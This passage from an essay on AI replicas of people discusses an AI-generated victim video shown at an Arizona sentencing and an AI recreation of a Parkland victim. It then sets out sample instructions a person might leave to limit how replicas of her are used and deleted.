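An American court faced a related question in 2025, when it sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas for shooting Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. A jury had convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him, with an imitation of his voice, introduced itself as an AI recreation, addressed Horcasitas and talked of forgiveness. The judge said that he "loved that AI" and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years in prison. The defence gave notice of an appeal, and Horcasitas's lawyer suggested that the higher court might consider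 whether the judge had improperly relied on the video.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script for the video, and software supplied the face and voice. The video was therefore a relative's statement, although Spitale and Germani describe the court as letting the victim "speak" at the sentencing. It was also a good example of substituted judgement. Wales told reporters that she wasn't ready to forgive Horcasitas herself but believed her brother would have, so she set aside her own feelings to say what she thought he would have said. Anyone who doubted the forgiveness could have asked her what she knew about her brother that made her believe he would forgive.

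A model's prediction would have been weaker evidence. If the family had given Pelkey's messages to a replica and asked it to address the man who shot him, nobody in the courtroom could have told whether the forgiveness came from Pelkey's faith or from the many forgiving speeches in the model's training text. Spitale and Germani also describe an AI recreation of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland shooting, whose parents made it for their gun-control campaign. The journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in 2025. Because it was answering Acosta's questions, its opinions were a model's predictions, even if they closely matched what Oliver's parents believe he would have said.

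Neither kind of statement is testimony, in which a witness tells a court what they saw or know, usually under oath, and the other side can question them. The jury had already found Horcasitas guilty, and the family didn't offer the video as proof of what happened on the road. Still, hearing forgiveness in the victim's voice could make a judge feel that the victim has given it. Wales could have spoken as herself, beginning with "I believe my brother would have forgiven you", which would have made it clear that the judgement was hers.

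### Leaving instructions about a replica

People can best prepare by answering the important questions while they still can. Ruth, the owner of the garden centre, could have a replica draft an advance directive, then correct the draft herself and discuss it with a doctor and the person who would decide for her. In a small comparison by Hsu and colleagues, 11 of 12 people preferred a planning website with AI assistants, which asked follow-up questions and explained treatments, to one without them. They also learned more and felt more confident in their decisions with the assistants.

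She should then write separate instructions for the replica itself. The one that orders her shrubs holds years of her words, and a worried relative might well ask it about a ventilator, though nobody built or tested it for that. Earp and colleagues would ask people which data a predictor may use and how much weight it should have against relatives' views. Spitale and Germani want limits on the purposes and users of a dead person's replica, and a family member or the estate in charge of it. Ruth's instructions might read:

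- My staff may use the buying replica to reorder our usual stock for 60 days after I become unable to decide. It may not sign contracts or sell the business.
- My friend Clare, who will make my medical decisions, may search my messages for anything I said about treatment and show it to my doctors. Nobody may use a replica's prediction as evidence of what I want.
- Nobody may use a replica to settle my estate, speak for me in court or talk to my family as me after my death.
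- Clare must have every replica of me deleted within 90 days of my death, and the buying replica as soon as its 60 days are over.

She should date the page, review it when her health or family changes, and give copies to Clare, her solicitor and the company that runs the replica. The page may not bind anyone. In Singapore, for instance, doctors deciding about resuscitation don't have to follow even an advance care plan, according to Sim and colleagues. A contract with the company may give the deletion rule more force than a private note would.

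The deletion rule also has to specify what counts as the replica. If the company supplies Ruth's record to the model in a prompt, it has to delete the record, its summaries, the saved conversations and any backups. If the company fine-tuned a model on her messages, it has to delete that model too, because deleting the messages wouldn't remove what the model learned from them. If Ruth wants Clare to keep the original messages, the instructions should state this, since anyone who has them could build another replica.
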